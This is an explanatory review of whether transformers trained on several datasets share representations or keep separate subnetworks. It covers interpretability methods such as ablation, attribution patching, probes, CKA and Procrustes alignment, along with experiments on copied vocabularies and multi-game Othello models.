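# Specialised and general-purpose transformers: do different training datasets produce separate subnetworks or one shared representation?

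## How one transformer could hold several separate networks

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models and many models of images, sound and scientific data. Developers often train one transformer on several kinds of data at once, such as English and French, prose and program code, or photographs and captions. This general-purpose model processes all of them with the same set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A specialised model is trained on only one kind of data.

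A transformer with one set of weights can process different datasets together or separately. It may use a shared representation, which is one internal encoding for everything, or it may contain subnetworks, which are subsets of its parts that each handle one dataset. For example, if a model trained on French and English uses the same parts for both, a pattern learned in one language can help with the other. With separate subnetworks, the general-purpose model amounts to two specialised models in one file, each with less capacity than it would have had alone.

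### Inside a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are short pieces of data such as words or fragments of words in text, or small patches in an image. The model first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream, and describes each layer as computing something from the stream and adding the result back. A final step turns the stream into a score for each possible next token.

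The layers contain attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) neurons. Attention heads move information between positions. For position i, a head computes r_i = Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j and adds W_O r_i to the stream, where x_j is the stream at position j, W_V and W_O are learned matrices, and the attention weight A_ij sets how much position j contributes. MLP neurons work on one position at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a simple nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream.

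This design leaves room for separate networks. Heads in the same layer run independently and their outputs add up, so one head could process French and another Python. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a head often works in only 64 or 128. Two heads can therefore avoid interacting by writing to subspaces (sets of directions) that do not overlap. But Elhage and colleagues also describe a pressure towards sharing, because space in the stream is scarce. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

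Training on a mixture of datasets differs little from ordinary training. At each step, the developers draw examples from the datasets in chosen proportions p_k, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the average prediction error, L(θ) = Σ_k p_k L_k(θ), where θ stands for all the weights and L_k is the error on dataset k. This sum does not reserve particular weights for particular datasets or directly reward sharing them, so any organisation has to arise from the data and how each dataset changes the common weights. Two datasets sometimes push the same weight in opposite directions (gradient conflict), and using separate weights for each is one way to resolve this. Mixture-of-experts models make separation easier because their layers contain several alternative blocks, and a learned router sends each token to a few of them.

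### Four possible outcomes

A transformer could process all datasets with the same components and the same encoding, or it could use a separate subnetwork for each dataset, with no overlap between them. It could also fall between these extremes, for instance with shared early layers that feed separate branches.

Two datasets can also use the same neurons but different directions, meaning different patterns of activity across those neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how a network can store more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions. They trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network stored only the two most important. When the features were mostly inactive, it stored more than two, along directions no longer at right angles. This causes interference,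 because one active feature looks like slight activity in others, but rarely active features are seldom active together, so the interference does little harm. Features from unlike datasets seem good candidates for sharing neurons in this way, since a French sentence and a protein sequence hardly ever appear in the same input.

The outcomes differ in what they predict:

| Outcome | Transfer to new data | Use of capacity | Damage when parts are missing |
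|---|---|---|---|
| One shared representation | Lessons from one dataset carry over to the others | Common structure stored once | All datasets suffer together |
| Disjoint subnetworks | No carry-over | Common structure stored once per dataset | Only the subnetwork's own dataset suffers |
| Shared parts with branches | Carry-over for whatever the shared parts compute | In between | Losing a shared part hurts all, losing a branch hurts one |
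| Same neurons, separate directions | Little, unless the directions line up | Economical, at the price of interference | Losing neurons hurts several datasets, losing one direction hurts mainly one |

The last row explains how two careful experiments on the same model can disagree, since an experimenter who removes neurons will report sharing and one who removes directions will report separation.

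### Measuring which outcome occurred

The most direct test is **ablation**, which means switching off or replacing some of a model's parts and measuring how much its accuracy on each task drops. Removing any parts does some harm, so the drop means little without a comparison. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) removed circuits, which are subnetworks that causal tests tie to one behaviour, and also removed the same number and type of randomly chosen parts. To test whether a circuit was specific to its task, they compared the damage to the task from removing its own circuit with the average damage from removing other tasks' circuits. A difference near zero means the circuit is not specific to that task.

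Ablation methods differ in what they substitute for the missing activation. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the average over a set of inputs, and resample ablation uses the activation from another input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses a constant chosen by optimisation. Zeros can push the model far from its usual activations, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), so some of the damage may come from the zeros themselves. Mean and resample ablation stay closer to normal operation, but they delete only information that varies across the chosen inputs. This matters with mixed data, because if every replacement input is French, the ablation doesn't remove whatever a part contributes by registering that the text is French.

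The main limitation of ablation is that other parts of the model can compensate for the part removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer made up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extends the finding to single attention heads, across several models and the whole range of pretraining text. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) offer an explanation in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. In four language models, they found one or two neurons that carried slightly more than half of the model's judgement of whether a statement was true. They gradually weakened that signal and measured 81 directions downstream of it. The contributions of 68 directions changed roughly linearly with the signal's strength, and 52 of those 68 opposed the signal. On this account,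 the opposition is already present in the intact model and shrinks when the signal is ablated, which offsets part of the loss. Under either explanation, the measured damage understates what the missing part did, so a model may use a part to process a dataset even if ablating that part doesn't harm its performance there.

**Attribution patching** is a shortcut for finding important parts. The slower method it approximates, activation patching, runs the model on a clean prompt, swaps in one part's activation from an altered prompt, and records the change in the output score. That takes a separate run for every part. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, counted 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in the language model Chinchilla 70B. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced in *Attribution Patching*, replaces the separate runs with a linear estimate:

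estimated effect = (a_altered − a_clean) · ∂L/∂a

where a is the part's activation, L is the output score, and the gradient comes from the clean run. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every part at once.

The estimate fails where the network is far from linear. Kramár and colleagues found two ways it can miss important parts. An attention weight may be saturated, so that the local gradient is near zero even though a full swap would change the output a lot. Or a part's direct and indirect effects may nearly cancel, so that a small error in either one can bring the estimated total close to zero. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the error to the layers after the patched part. To leading order, this error is ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. For the five parts with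 the largest true effects, the average error ran from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects, depending on model and task. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by the estimate.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) also reports a weak correlation between estimated and true scores (R² = 0.27), with the estimates about double the true scores. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation in one robot-control model. The method seems best suited to producing a shortlist to check with activation patching.

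**Jaccard overlap** compares the sets of parts that two tasks use:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap between two sets of neurons is the number they share divided by the number of distinct neurons in the two sets combined. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for disjoint ones. Suppose a model has 1,000 neurons and two tasks each use 50 of them, with 10 in common. The tasks use 90 distinct neurons between them, so the overlap is 10/90, or about 0.11. Two random sets of 50 would share only 50 × 50 / 1,000 = 2.5 neurons on average, for an overlap of about 2.5/97.5, or 0.026. The tasks therefore share four times as many neurons as expected by chance, even though their overlap is low.

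The overlap expected by chance also rises with the size of the sets. If each task used 300 of the 1,000 neurons, two unrelated tasks would share about 90 and score 90/510 = 0.18, which is higher than the related pair's 0.11. An overlap score is therefore almost impossible to interpret without the set sizes. Any fault in the method used to choose the sets also affects the score. When Li and Subramani used two attribution methods on the same task, the sets of heads and MLP blocks overlapped by only 0.23, whereas one of those methods gave an average overlap of 0.56 between different tasks. The score is also based only on which parts are shared, so it can't show whether tasks use separate directions within the same neurons.

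**Linear probes** and CKA examine what the activations encode. A probe is a simple classifier. For example, it might predict that a property is present when w · a + b is positive, where a is the activation vector. The experimenter fits w and b and leaves the model unchanged. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but the model may not use it. Ahmad and colleagues found a similar gap without probes, where some directions that write words for truth or falsity had no effect on the verdict or pushed against it. Probes can also miss large differences in how activations are arranged. *Multi-Task Pretraining Drives Representational Convergence* reports a linear map of the world in each of a set of small models trained on geographical tasks, although their activations form shapes as different as threads, sheets and scattered clusters.

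**CKA** (centred kernel alignment) does compare arrangements. Pass the same n inputs through two models, or two layers, and collect the activations in matrices X and Y with one row per input, subtracting the average from each column. In its linear form,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is high when inputs that lie close together in X also lie close together in Y. Rotating either set of activations leaves it unchanged, so CKA cannot reveal whether two representations use the same neurons. It also needs matched inputs. For pictures and text, that means pairing each image with its caption.

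Its scores can be high even for unrelated activations. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that this false baseline grows with the ratio of dimensions d to inputs n. For pure noise of equal strength in every direction, the formula gives about d/(n + d), so 1,024 dimensions and 1,024 inputs produce a score near 0.5. Comparing every layer of one model with every layer of another and reporting the best match inflates the score further. They correct for this by shuffling the rows of Y many times, recomputing the score each time, and counting only what exceeds the shuffled scores.

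### Two expectations about joint training

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. One of their reasons is the Multitask Scaling Hypothesis, which holds that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so models trained on more tasks are more likely to arrive at similar ones. They add that large models are better able to find the best solution and that networks favour simple solutions. If they are right, the best image model would be one that was also trained on sentences.

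*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from theory, which is that task diversity drives convergence, provided the tasks together span the structure underlying the data.

The constraint argument does not show that a single model must use one shared representation. A network that keeps N separate specialists side by side can also do all N tasks, so it remains in the set of solutions that shrinks as tasks are added. Either limited capacity or a preference for simple solutions has to rule it out, and for a very large model the argument depends mostly on the preference for simplicity. Huh and colleagues limit their claim to systems that must do well on many tasks. They accept that narrow systems, such as one that predicts protein structure and one that keeps a car in its lane, may have little in common.

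Huh and colleagues compared separate models. Among 78 image models, the more capable ones represented images more similarly to one another, and better language models agreed more with image models about which items are neighbours. Agreement between image and language models reached only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1. That is well above the 0.01 or so expected by chance, but Huh and colleagues leave open whether it counts as strong. When Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis with their correction, the agreement about neighbours survived, but the rising trend in CKA largely disappeared. Networks could converge in this weaker sense and still have a good deal of separate machinery.

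The opposite expectation is that dissimilar tasks interfere with each other and are better learned in separate weights. It is based on catastrophic forgetting, in which a network learning a new task overwrites what it learned for an old one. Renn, Sotnek and colleagues (2022), in *The Multiple Subnetwork Hypothesis*, note that forgetting is worst when the tasks have little in common, and that giving each task its own weights is the most reliable way to prevent it.

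In an early test of joint training, sharing one network across tasks improved performance on tasks with little data and barely reduced it on tasks with a lot. *One Model To Learn Them All* (Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues, 2017) introduced the MultiModel, which combined attention with other kinds of layers and learned eight tasks at once: image classification, captioning, speech recognition, grammatical parsing and four directions of translation. It had a large shared body, with small input and output networks for each type of data. The jointly trained model scored 41% on speech recognition, compared with 23% for the same design trained on that task alone. On ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset, it scored 66%, compared with 67%. Parsing also improved slightly when trained with ImageNet alone, with fully correct parse trees rising from 11.7% to 12.7%. Kaiser and colleagues conjectured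 that the two tasks share some basic computations.

They did not look inside the model to check. The joint model's mixture-of-experts layers also had 240 experts each, against 60 for the single-task models, so some of the benefit may come from its larger size.

Renn and colleagues instead enforced separation, using masks in simple feedforward networks so that no weight served more than one task. In one experiment, they divided a network into five subnetworks, each with 20% of the weights, and trained each to classify pictures of clothing. The subnetworks reached 90% to 92% accuracy, compared with 92% for a full network. In another, a single network classified handwritten digits with 99% accuracy and clothing with 90%, compared with 99% and 92% for two dedicated networks. Because the tasks shared no weights, learning could not transfer between them. The user also had to specify which task's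 weights to switch on.

These results show that disjoint subnetworks can coexist in one network with little loss of performance. Because the masks imposed the separation, the results are not evidence that ordinary training would produce it. They do weaken the argument that limited capacity forces tasks to share weights, at least for tasks this easy, where a fifth of the weights did almost as well as all of them.

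## The same text in several vocabularies

Renn and colleagues used masks to keep their subnetworks apart. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, asked whether ordinary training also keeps datasets apart. They trained language models on several copies of English, each written in its own set of tokens. A model would gain a great deal by treating the copies as one language, because it could then learn English once instead of several times.

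Howe and Wingate use the term compartmentalisation for a model learning the same structure separately for each form in which it appears. Outside the laboratory, the forms might be English and Swahili versions of a fact, or Python and Haskell versions of a function. They expected compartmentalisation to waste both data and capacity. If one form makes up a fraction ε of the data, and the model learns nothing about it from the rest, the model may need 1/ε times as much data to learn that form equally well. Storing the same structure c times also uses capacity, so the model may level off at a worse result however long it trains.

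### Copying the vocabulary

A language model receives text as a list of token numbers. With a vocabulary of V tokens (16,384 in the main experiments), the numbers run from 0 to V − 1. Howe and Wingate enlarged the vocabulary to cV tokens, and they wrote a passage in copy j by adding jV to each of its numbers:

number in copy j = t + jV

If "apple" is token 500, for example, it becomes 16,884 in copy 1 and 33,268 in copy 2. Each token number has its own embedding (the vector the model looks up for that token) and its own output weights. These start out random, so nothing initially marks 500 and 16,884 as the same word. The text has the same statistics in every copy, and each copy makes up an equal share of the training data.

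Unlike these artificial languages, natural languages differ in grammar and often have some tokens in common, such as names and numbers. The advantage of the artificial case is that the text is the same in every vocabulary, so differences in content can't explain a failure to share representations.

Howe and Wingate trained models of six sizes, from 1.1 million to about 1 billion parameters, on text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Each model trained for a million steps, or about 131 billion tokens, which is between 6 and 5,000 times the amount usually recommended for models of these sizes. Extra copies of the vocabulary enlarge the embeddings and output weights, but not the layers in between, which do the computation.

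### What the copies cost

Howe and Wingate measured the waste of data by comparing each model with one of the same design trained on a single copy. They counted the steps each model took to reach a chosen loss (the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token). In the 41.9-million-parameter model, reaching a loss of 4.5 took 5.0 times as many steps with eight copies as with one. The slowdown grew with the number of copies throughout training.

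For eight copies with no sharing and unlimited capacity, the simple argument about data predicts an eightfold slowdown. The lower figure could mean that the copies shared something. It could also be a side effect of the training settings. Each step contained 131,072 tokens and the learning rate was very low, so early progress may have depended more on the number of steps than on the amount of text.

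The final loss also rose with the number of copies. In the 14.7-million-parameter model, it was 3.932 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) for one copy, 0.154 higher for two and 0.310 higher for four. The probability given to the correct token was typically 14% lower with two copies than with one, and 27% lower with four.

A further experiment suggests that the copies compete for the network's capacity. Howe and Wingate kept English in one vocabulary of a two-vocabulary model and varied what the other contained. When the second vocabulary held Russian or more English, the model did worse on the first than a model trained on English alone. When the second held random tokens, the model did as well as the English-only one. Random tokens contain almost nothing to learn, so they take up little capacity. The second copy of English took up capacity, as Russian did, even though it had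 the same grammar as the first.

### A shared solution exists

Howe and Wingate showed in two ways that a model of this size can handle several vocabularies at once without a loss. They first gave each word the same initial embedding in every copy, then let training change the copies independently. With this start, models with two copies matched the single-copy baseline at all four sizes they tried, and so did the 14.7-million-parameter model with eight copies.

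They also took a finished single-copy model, duplicated its embeddings and output weights to make two, four or eight copies, and trained it for another 20,000 steps. Right after duplication, the model gives "apple" the same score in every copy. With c copies, each version therefore gets 1/c of the probability, which adds ln c to the loss, or about 2.1 nats for eight copies. The loss returned to its earlier level within about 2,000 steps.

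One set of internal layers can therefore process eight copies with no measurable increase in loss. This arrangement persists when training starts from it, but it did not emerge in a million steps of training from random embeddings.

### Facts learned in one copy

Average loss mostly reflects common patterns such as grammar, so it says little about whether a particular fact carries over. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, tested this with two copies of English. They invented 2,048 facts, for instance that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They added short texts about each fact to the training data, aiming for 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 appearances in each copy. Then they asked multiple-choice questions in copy A and fitted the equation

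accuracy in A = α + β_A N_A + β_B N_B

where N_A and N_B are the numbers of times the fact appeared in each copy. The score is 100 × β_B / β_A. It is 100% if reading a fact in copy B helps as much as reading it in copy A, and 0% if it doesn't help at all.

The score was −2.6% for a 360-million-parameter model and −1.5% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Both differ from zero only by noise. Giving the smaller model the same documents in both copies raised its score only to −0.1%.

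Copying the initial embeddings raised the score to 78.6%, well short of the 100% that fully shared embeddings would give. Some facts therefore still fail to transfer between vocabularies, even though copying removes the whole increase in loss. The exact figure is uncertain because it comes from a straight-line fit, and a curve that allows for diminishing returns gives 45.1%. Gaber and colleagues conclude that matching embeddings diverge during training when nothing keeps them the same.

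They also measured how much the copies have to share. The score was 8.6% when matching tokens permanently shared 20% of their embedding dimensions, and 82.7% when they shared 50%. When the copies instead used identical tokens for the most frequent 2% of the vocabulary, which makes up half of all running text, the score was 59.9%. The shared tokens have to mean the same thing in both copies. When both used one vocabulary but the meanings were scrambled in the second, the score fell to −2.6%.

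### Attempts to merge the copies

A natural remedy is to show the model translations. Howe and Wingate turned part of the training data into pairs that give the same passage in two randomly chosen copies. They also added a learned vector to each embedding to label its copy, which made the second half of each pair fully predictable. The models quickly learned to translate. In the 14.7-million-parameter model, the loss on the second half fell below 0.04 nats by about step 60,000 and eventually approached 0.002.

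This skill barely helped with ordinary text. For most numbers of copies, adding pairs left the final loss the same or slightly worse. The loss improved only with eight copies and a large share of pairs. At about 1 billion parameters, the eight-copy model ended 0.35 to 0.44 nats above the single-copy baseline when up to a quarter of the data was paired, and 0.19 to 0.24 above it when at least half was. With two copies, the gap grew from 0.15 to 0.24 nats as the share of pairs rose.

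One possible reason is that the pairs are too easy. Both halves contain the same words in the same order, so a model can look back a fixed distance and convert the token number with a lookup table. It doesn't need a common encoding of what the passage means.

Translated text also has limited benefits in experiments with real languages. Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, trained four English–Finnish models in which translated sentences made up between 0% and 5% of the data. The representations of the two languages were about equally similar in all four models. Even the model trained without translations developed a partly shared representation in its middle layers, so real languages seem to contain cues that the copies lack.

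Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining*, trained models on whole documents joined to their translations. This alone did not consistently improve language understanding. When they followed it with ordinary training, the English–French model scored 34.0 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 19.3 for ordinary training of the same length. Understanding improved by less than one percentage point. The order of training may therefore matter, though mainly for tasks that involve both languages at once.

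Howe and Wingate then tried weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step, so that weights that do little to reduce the loss tend towards zero. It made almost no difference without paired data. With three quarters of the data in pairs, strong weight decay lowered the loss for six copies to about 4.07 nats, close to the best result for eight (4.035). The loss for five copies stayed near 4.34 whatever the setting. The model trained on eight copies therefore reached a lower loss on each copy than the model trained on five.

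The strongest remedy was a contrastive loss, an extra training objective applied halfway through the network. It rewards the model when the same passage produces similar activations in two copies and different passages produce dissimilar ones. Each training step used 32 passages, so the model had to pick out the right match from among 31 wrong ones. These are the results for the 14.7-million-parameter model:

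| Copies | Extra loss without the contrastive objective (nats) | Extra loss with it (nats) | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.160 | None |
| 4 | 0.310 | 0.228 | 26% |
| 6 | About 0.37 | 0.063 | 83% |
| 8 | About 0.42 | 0.067 | 84% |

The failure at two copies is partly due to using only 32 passages per step. With 512, the objective closed about 43% of the gap. Howe and Wingate tried the objective only at this model size, and it requires the whole dataset in every copy, which is rarely possible with real languages.

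### Why more copies can be easier to merge

All three remedies worked better with more copies, and Howe and Wingate are not certain why. Earlier work with copied languages offers some clues. Karthikeyan K and colleagues introduced the method in 2020, as did Dufter and Schütze separately. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues used it to study what happens when one copy is more common than another in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024).

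They trained on 1.2 billion tokens of English books and measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model trained on all the text in one vocabulary reached 21.9, and a model trained on half of the text reached 25.3. When they split the whole text evenly between two copies of the vocabulary, perplexity was 26.1 on each, slightly worse than training on half the text alone. The gap between 26.1 and 21.9 is 0.18 nats of loss, close to the 0.154 that Howe and Wingate later found with different text and a different model.

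Ten equal copies gave a perplexity of about 35.5, far worse than 21.9. But a model trained on only a tenth of the text, in one vocabulary, reached 48.4, so each copy did benefit from the other nine. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that limited capacity forces the model to share representations between copies. A network may have room for two separate versions of English but not ten. The effect of weight decay fits this explanation, because decay penalises the extra weights that duplicate representations need.

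Capacity can't be the whole explanation, because an uneven split led to sharing even with only two copies. When one copy had 90% of the text, perplexity on the rare copy was 32.8, about what a single-language model would achieve with twice as much text. Matching embeddings also became more similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.28, compared with 0.02 for the even split. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) Perhaps the model learns English from the common copy first, and connecting the rare copy to that is then easier than learning it from scratch. The effect was stronger in a larger model and weaker for real English and French, where the benefit to the rarer language shrank or vanished with longer training and the representations did not become more alike.

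Early training also seems decisive in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (Blum, Filippova and colleagues, 2025), which trained very small transformers on facts written in two artificial languages. The models either unified the languages early on or kept them apart, and only the unified models could use a fact learned in one language when tested in the other. Separation was more likely when the language of a sentence was easy to recognise and helped to predict its content.

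Howe and Wingate's copies are an extreme case of the first condition, since any single token identifies the copy. They also meet a version of the second, because the copy determines which part of the vocabulary the next token comes from, although it is unrelated to the topic. With eight equal copies, knowing the copy lowers the loss by up to ln 8, or about 2.1 nats per token. A new model can therefore reduce its loss substantially by sorting text by copy before it has learned much English.

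### Two languages and two formats

Howe and Wingate propose using separate vocabularies to measure sharing in real data. The method compares three models of the same design. The first learns one form of the data, such as English. The second learns two forms, such as English and Chinese, with the usual single vocabulary for both. The third learns both forms with a separate vocabulary for each, which is meant to represent joint training without sharing. If the second model performs about as well as the first, the two forms share a lot. If it performs like the third, they share little, and if it performs worse than the third, they interfere with each other.

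They first applied this to English and Chinese Wikipedia, with 767 million tokens of each and models of 87 to 620 million parameters. The ordinary joint models were much closer to the separate-vocabulary models than to the English-only ones, which suggests little sharing. But English and Chinese share few tokens, so an ordinary vocabulary is already nearly separate for this pair. The comparison mostly shows how much those few shared tokens help. *False Friends Are Not Foes* (2025) reports that any overlap in vocabulary helps skills transfer between languages. Howe and Wingate also trained for only 5,000 steps, and they make no claim about larger models.

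A more general weakness of the yardstick is that it relies on models with separate vocabularies not sharing representations, but Schäfer and colleagues' ten copies did. So if the separate-vocabulary model shares a good deal, a joint model that matches it might too.

In the second application, the two forms were biographies and question-and-answer pairs about 15,000 invented people. Howe and Wingate trained models with 35 million parameters and tested whether they could complete a biography with the right fact. Averaged over three runs, models trained only on biographies got 83.8% right, while models trained on both forms got 51.5% with separate vocabularies and 18.8% with a common one. Models whose training data included questions answered nearly all of them correctly.

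The joint model had therefore stored the facts, since it could answer questions about them, but it mostly failed to use them when completing a biography. A single shared store of facts would have served both purposes. Howe and Wingate conclude that the formats compete for capacity and that the easier one wins, while separate vocabularies partly protect the biographies. Some of that protection may come from size, because a second vocabulary adds embeddings, which give the model more room for facts. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) finds a similar division in pretrained language models, which store facts separately for different kinds of task.

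### Whether the copies have separate subnetworks

The rise in loss shows that the model fails to reuse much of what it learns, but not where the duplicated material is. Each copy could have its own heads and neurons, or all the copies could share the same neurons but be represented in different directions. Howe and Wingate did not run the ablations that could distinguish these cases.

They compared activations for the same passage in different copies, using cosine similarity. This measure misses structure that the copies share but represent in different directions, as when one copy's activations are a rotated version of another's. Their results suggest that this matters, because cosine similarity showed no clear change when weight decay sharply reduced the loss for six copies, even though the copies had presumably begun to share something.

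Gaber and colleagues looked for such hidden structure in the embeddings of their two-copy models. Matching tokens had a cosine similarity of about 0.01, which rose to 0.56 after applying a single linear map fitted on other tokens. The two copies in one model were about as similar in structure as embeddings from two separately trained models. The model had apparently learned the same structure of English twice, with no link between corresponding words. This is good evidence that the embeddings are duplicated, but the two copies could still share the layers above them.

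Schäfer and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about those layers. They compared the weight changes that matching passages in the two copies would cause. The average cosine similarity between these changes was 0.07 when the text was split evenly between the copies, and 0.53 when one copy had 90% of it. Separate subnetworks would produce a value near zero, but so would unrelated changes to the same weights.

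Howe and Wingate's training settings were also unusual. They cut the text into passages of only 64 tokens, kept the learning rate constant at 0.00002 and ran most experiments once. A higher rate, or longer passages that give more context, might have helped the models connect the copies. Gaber and colleagues used passages of 2,048 tokens and a more conventional learning-rate schedule and still found no transfer of facts, although they too ran each experiment once.

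Increasing model size has not removed the problem for exact copies. The gap in loss for two copies was about 0.15 nats at both 14.7 million and 1 billion parameters, and facts still did not transfer at 7 billion. Scale may help somewhat for real languages, as Gaber and colleagues' score for English and Arabic rose from 0.9% at 360 million parameters to 5.9% at 7 billion.

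## Two board games in one transformer

The experiments with copied vocabularies kept the text the same and changed only the tokens. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) mostly did the opposite, training small transformers on pairs of board games that use the same tokens for the same squares but have different rules. The models represented the two boards in much the same way, and in the pair with the most similar rules, a small circuit in the middle layers handled the differences. This is probably the clearest controlled evidence that one transformer can share a representation between datasets.

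### Othello models

Othello is a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board. The players take turns placing a piece, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's own. The trapped pieces then change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a transformer that learns to predict legal next moves from a list of moves, without being given the board or the rules. Probes could recover the state of the board from its activations.

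Those probes were small neural networks, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that linear probes are enough if they classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the current player's point of view, rather than as black, white or empty. A linear probe also gives a direction in the residual stream for each state of each square. Adding the direction for "C3 is mine" makes the model predict moves as if the player had a piece on C3, so the model's predictions depend on this representation of the board.

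*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a rough division of labour among the model's eight layers. The first five mainly work out the state of the board. Many neurons in the next two detect patterns of pieces that make a particular move legal.

### Four games

Chawla and colleagues define a game by its starting board, a rule for which moves are legal, and a rule for how a move changes the board. They used four games:

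| Game | Legal moves | Trapped pieces | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Must trap a line of pieces | All change colour | Standard |
| NoMidFlip | As in Classic | Only the two at the ends of the line change colour | Standard |
| DelFlank | Must be next to one of the player's own pieces | Leave the board | Standard |
| Iago | As in Classic | As in Classic | Scrambled |

DelFlank also has a different starting position. Iago uses the same 64 tokens as Classic but reassigns them with a fixed scramble, so the token for C3 in Classic might mean F7 in Iago. Chawla and colleagues nevertheless describe the two vocabularies as disjoint.

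Every model had eight layers, with eight attention heads in each and 512 dimensions in the residual stream. Single-game models trained on 20 million random games, and mixed models trained on 40 million, half from each of two games. Some games allow more moves than others, which makes raw losses hard to compare, so Chawla and colleagues used the score

α = 1 − D(P‖Q) / D(P‖U)

where P is the ideal prediction, Q is the model's prediction, U gives every move the same probability, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0. A model that is confidently wrong scores below 0.

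The single-game models scored between 0.988 and 0.997, and the mixed models between 0.983 and 0.996. The mixed models were trained on as many examples of each game as the corresponding single-game models, but scored slightly lower in all eight comparisons. The differences are about the size of the margins of error. There is no sign that learning a second game helped with the first, although such high scores leave little room for improvement.

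### One board for two sets of rules

To compare how a mixed model represents each game's board, Chawla and colleagues trained a separate set of probes for each game. Each set contains 192 directions per layer, one for each of the three possible states of the 64 squares. They measured the cosine similarity between corresponding directions, such as "C3 is mine" in Classic and "C3 is mine" in NoMidFlip. The similarity was about 0.95 for Classic and NoMidFlip in the early and late layers, and about 0.67 for Classic and DelFlank.

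They also tested whether the model uses the directions interchangeably. They picked a square, added the probe direction for a different state of that square at every layer, and checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. Directions from one game worked almost as well on the other game's boards as that game's own directions did, even for Classic and DelFlank.

This evidence is strong for NoMidFlip, where the directions are nearly the same anyway, but weaker for DelFlank. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.67 to the right direction still pushes two thirds as hard along it, and a large push at all eight layers might be enough to change the prediction. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully tune the push's strength and that applying it at every layer may be excessive.

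The set-up also makes sharing hard to avoid. When an opening is legal in both games, the model receives the same input and computes the same activations whichever game the opening came from, so it can't use separate subnetworks for the two games until a move distinguishes them. In the copied-vocabulary experiments, by contrast, the first token already identified the copy.

### Scrambled tokens and rotated boards

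For Classic and Iago, the cosine similarity between matching directions was about 0.03, no higher than for random probes. Two unrelated boards could produce this result, but so could two boards with the same structure, one rotated relative to the other. Cosine similarity only detects directions that match without rotation. If two people draw the same town and one turns the paper by 90 degrees, the church is in a different place on each sheet, but the distances and angles between landmarks are the same, and turning one sheet back makes the maps match.

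**Procrustes alignment** finds the best such turn in a space with many dimensions. Put one set of vectors in the rows of a matrix X and the matching vectors in the rows of Y. The method finds the matrix R that minimises

‖XR − Y‖², subject to RᵀR = I

The solution is R = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition (a standard way of factoring a matrix) of XᵀY. The condition RᵀR = I allows only rotations and reflections. These preserve every length and angle, so the method can't stretch or bend one arrangement to fit another.

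A separate rotation at each layer raised the similarity between Classic and Iago from 0.03 to 0.98. DelFlank's similarity to Classic also rose, from 0.67 to more than 0.90 in most layers. Random probes reached 0.68 after the same treatment. This baseline is high because a rotation in 512 dimensions has 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 adjustable values, more than the 192 × 512 = 98,304 numbers in a set of probes, so the method can partly align even unrelated directions.

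Chawla and colleagues fitted these rotations to the same probes that they then compared, so their test on new data is more convincing. They fitted a single rotation to matching activations, taken from all layers and positions, for games written in both Classic and Iago tokens. They then gave the model new Classic games, rotated the activations at one layer, and let the remaining layers run as usual. The model predicted the right moves in Iago's tokens. Its score was nearly perfect when they applied the rotation at any of layers 1 to 7, compared with −2.9 without it.

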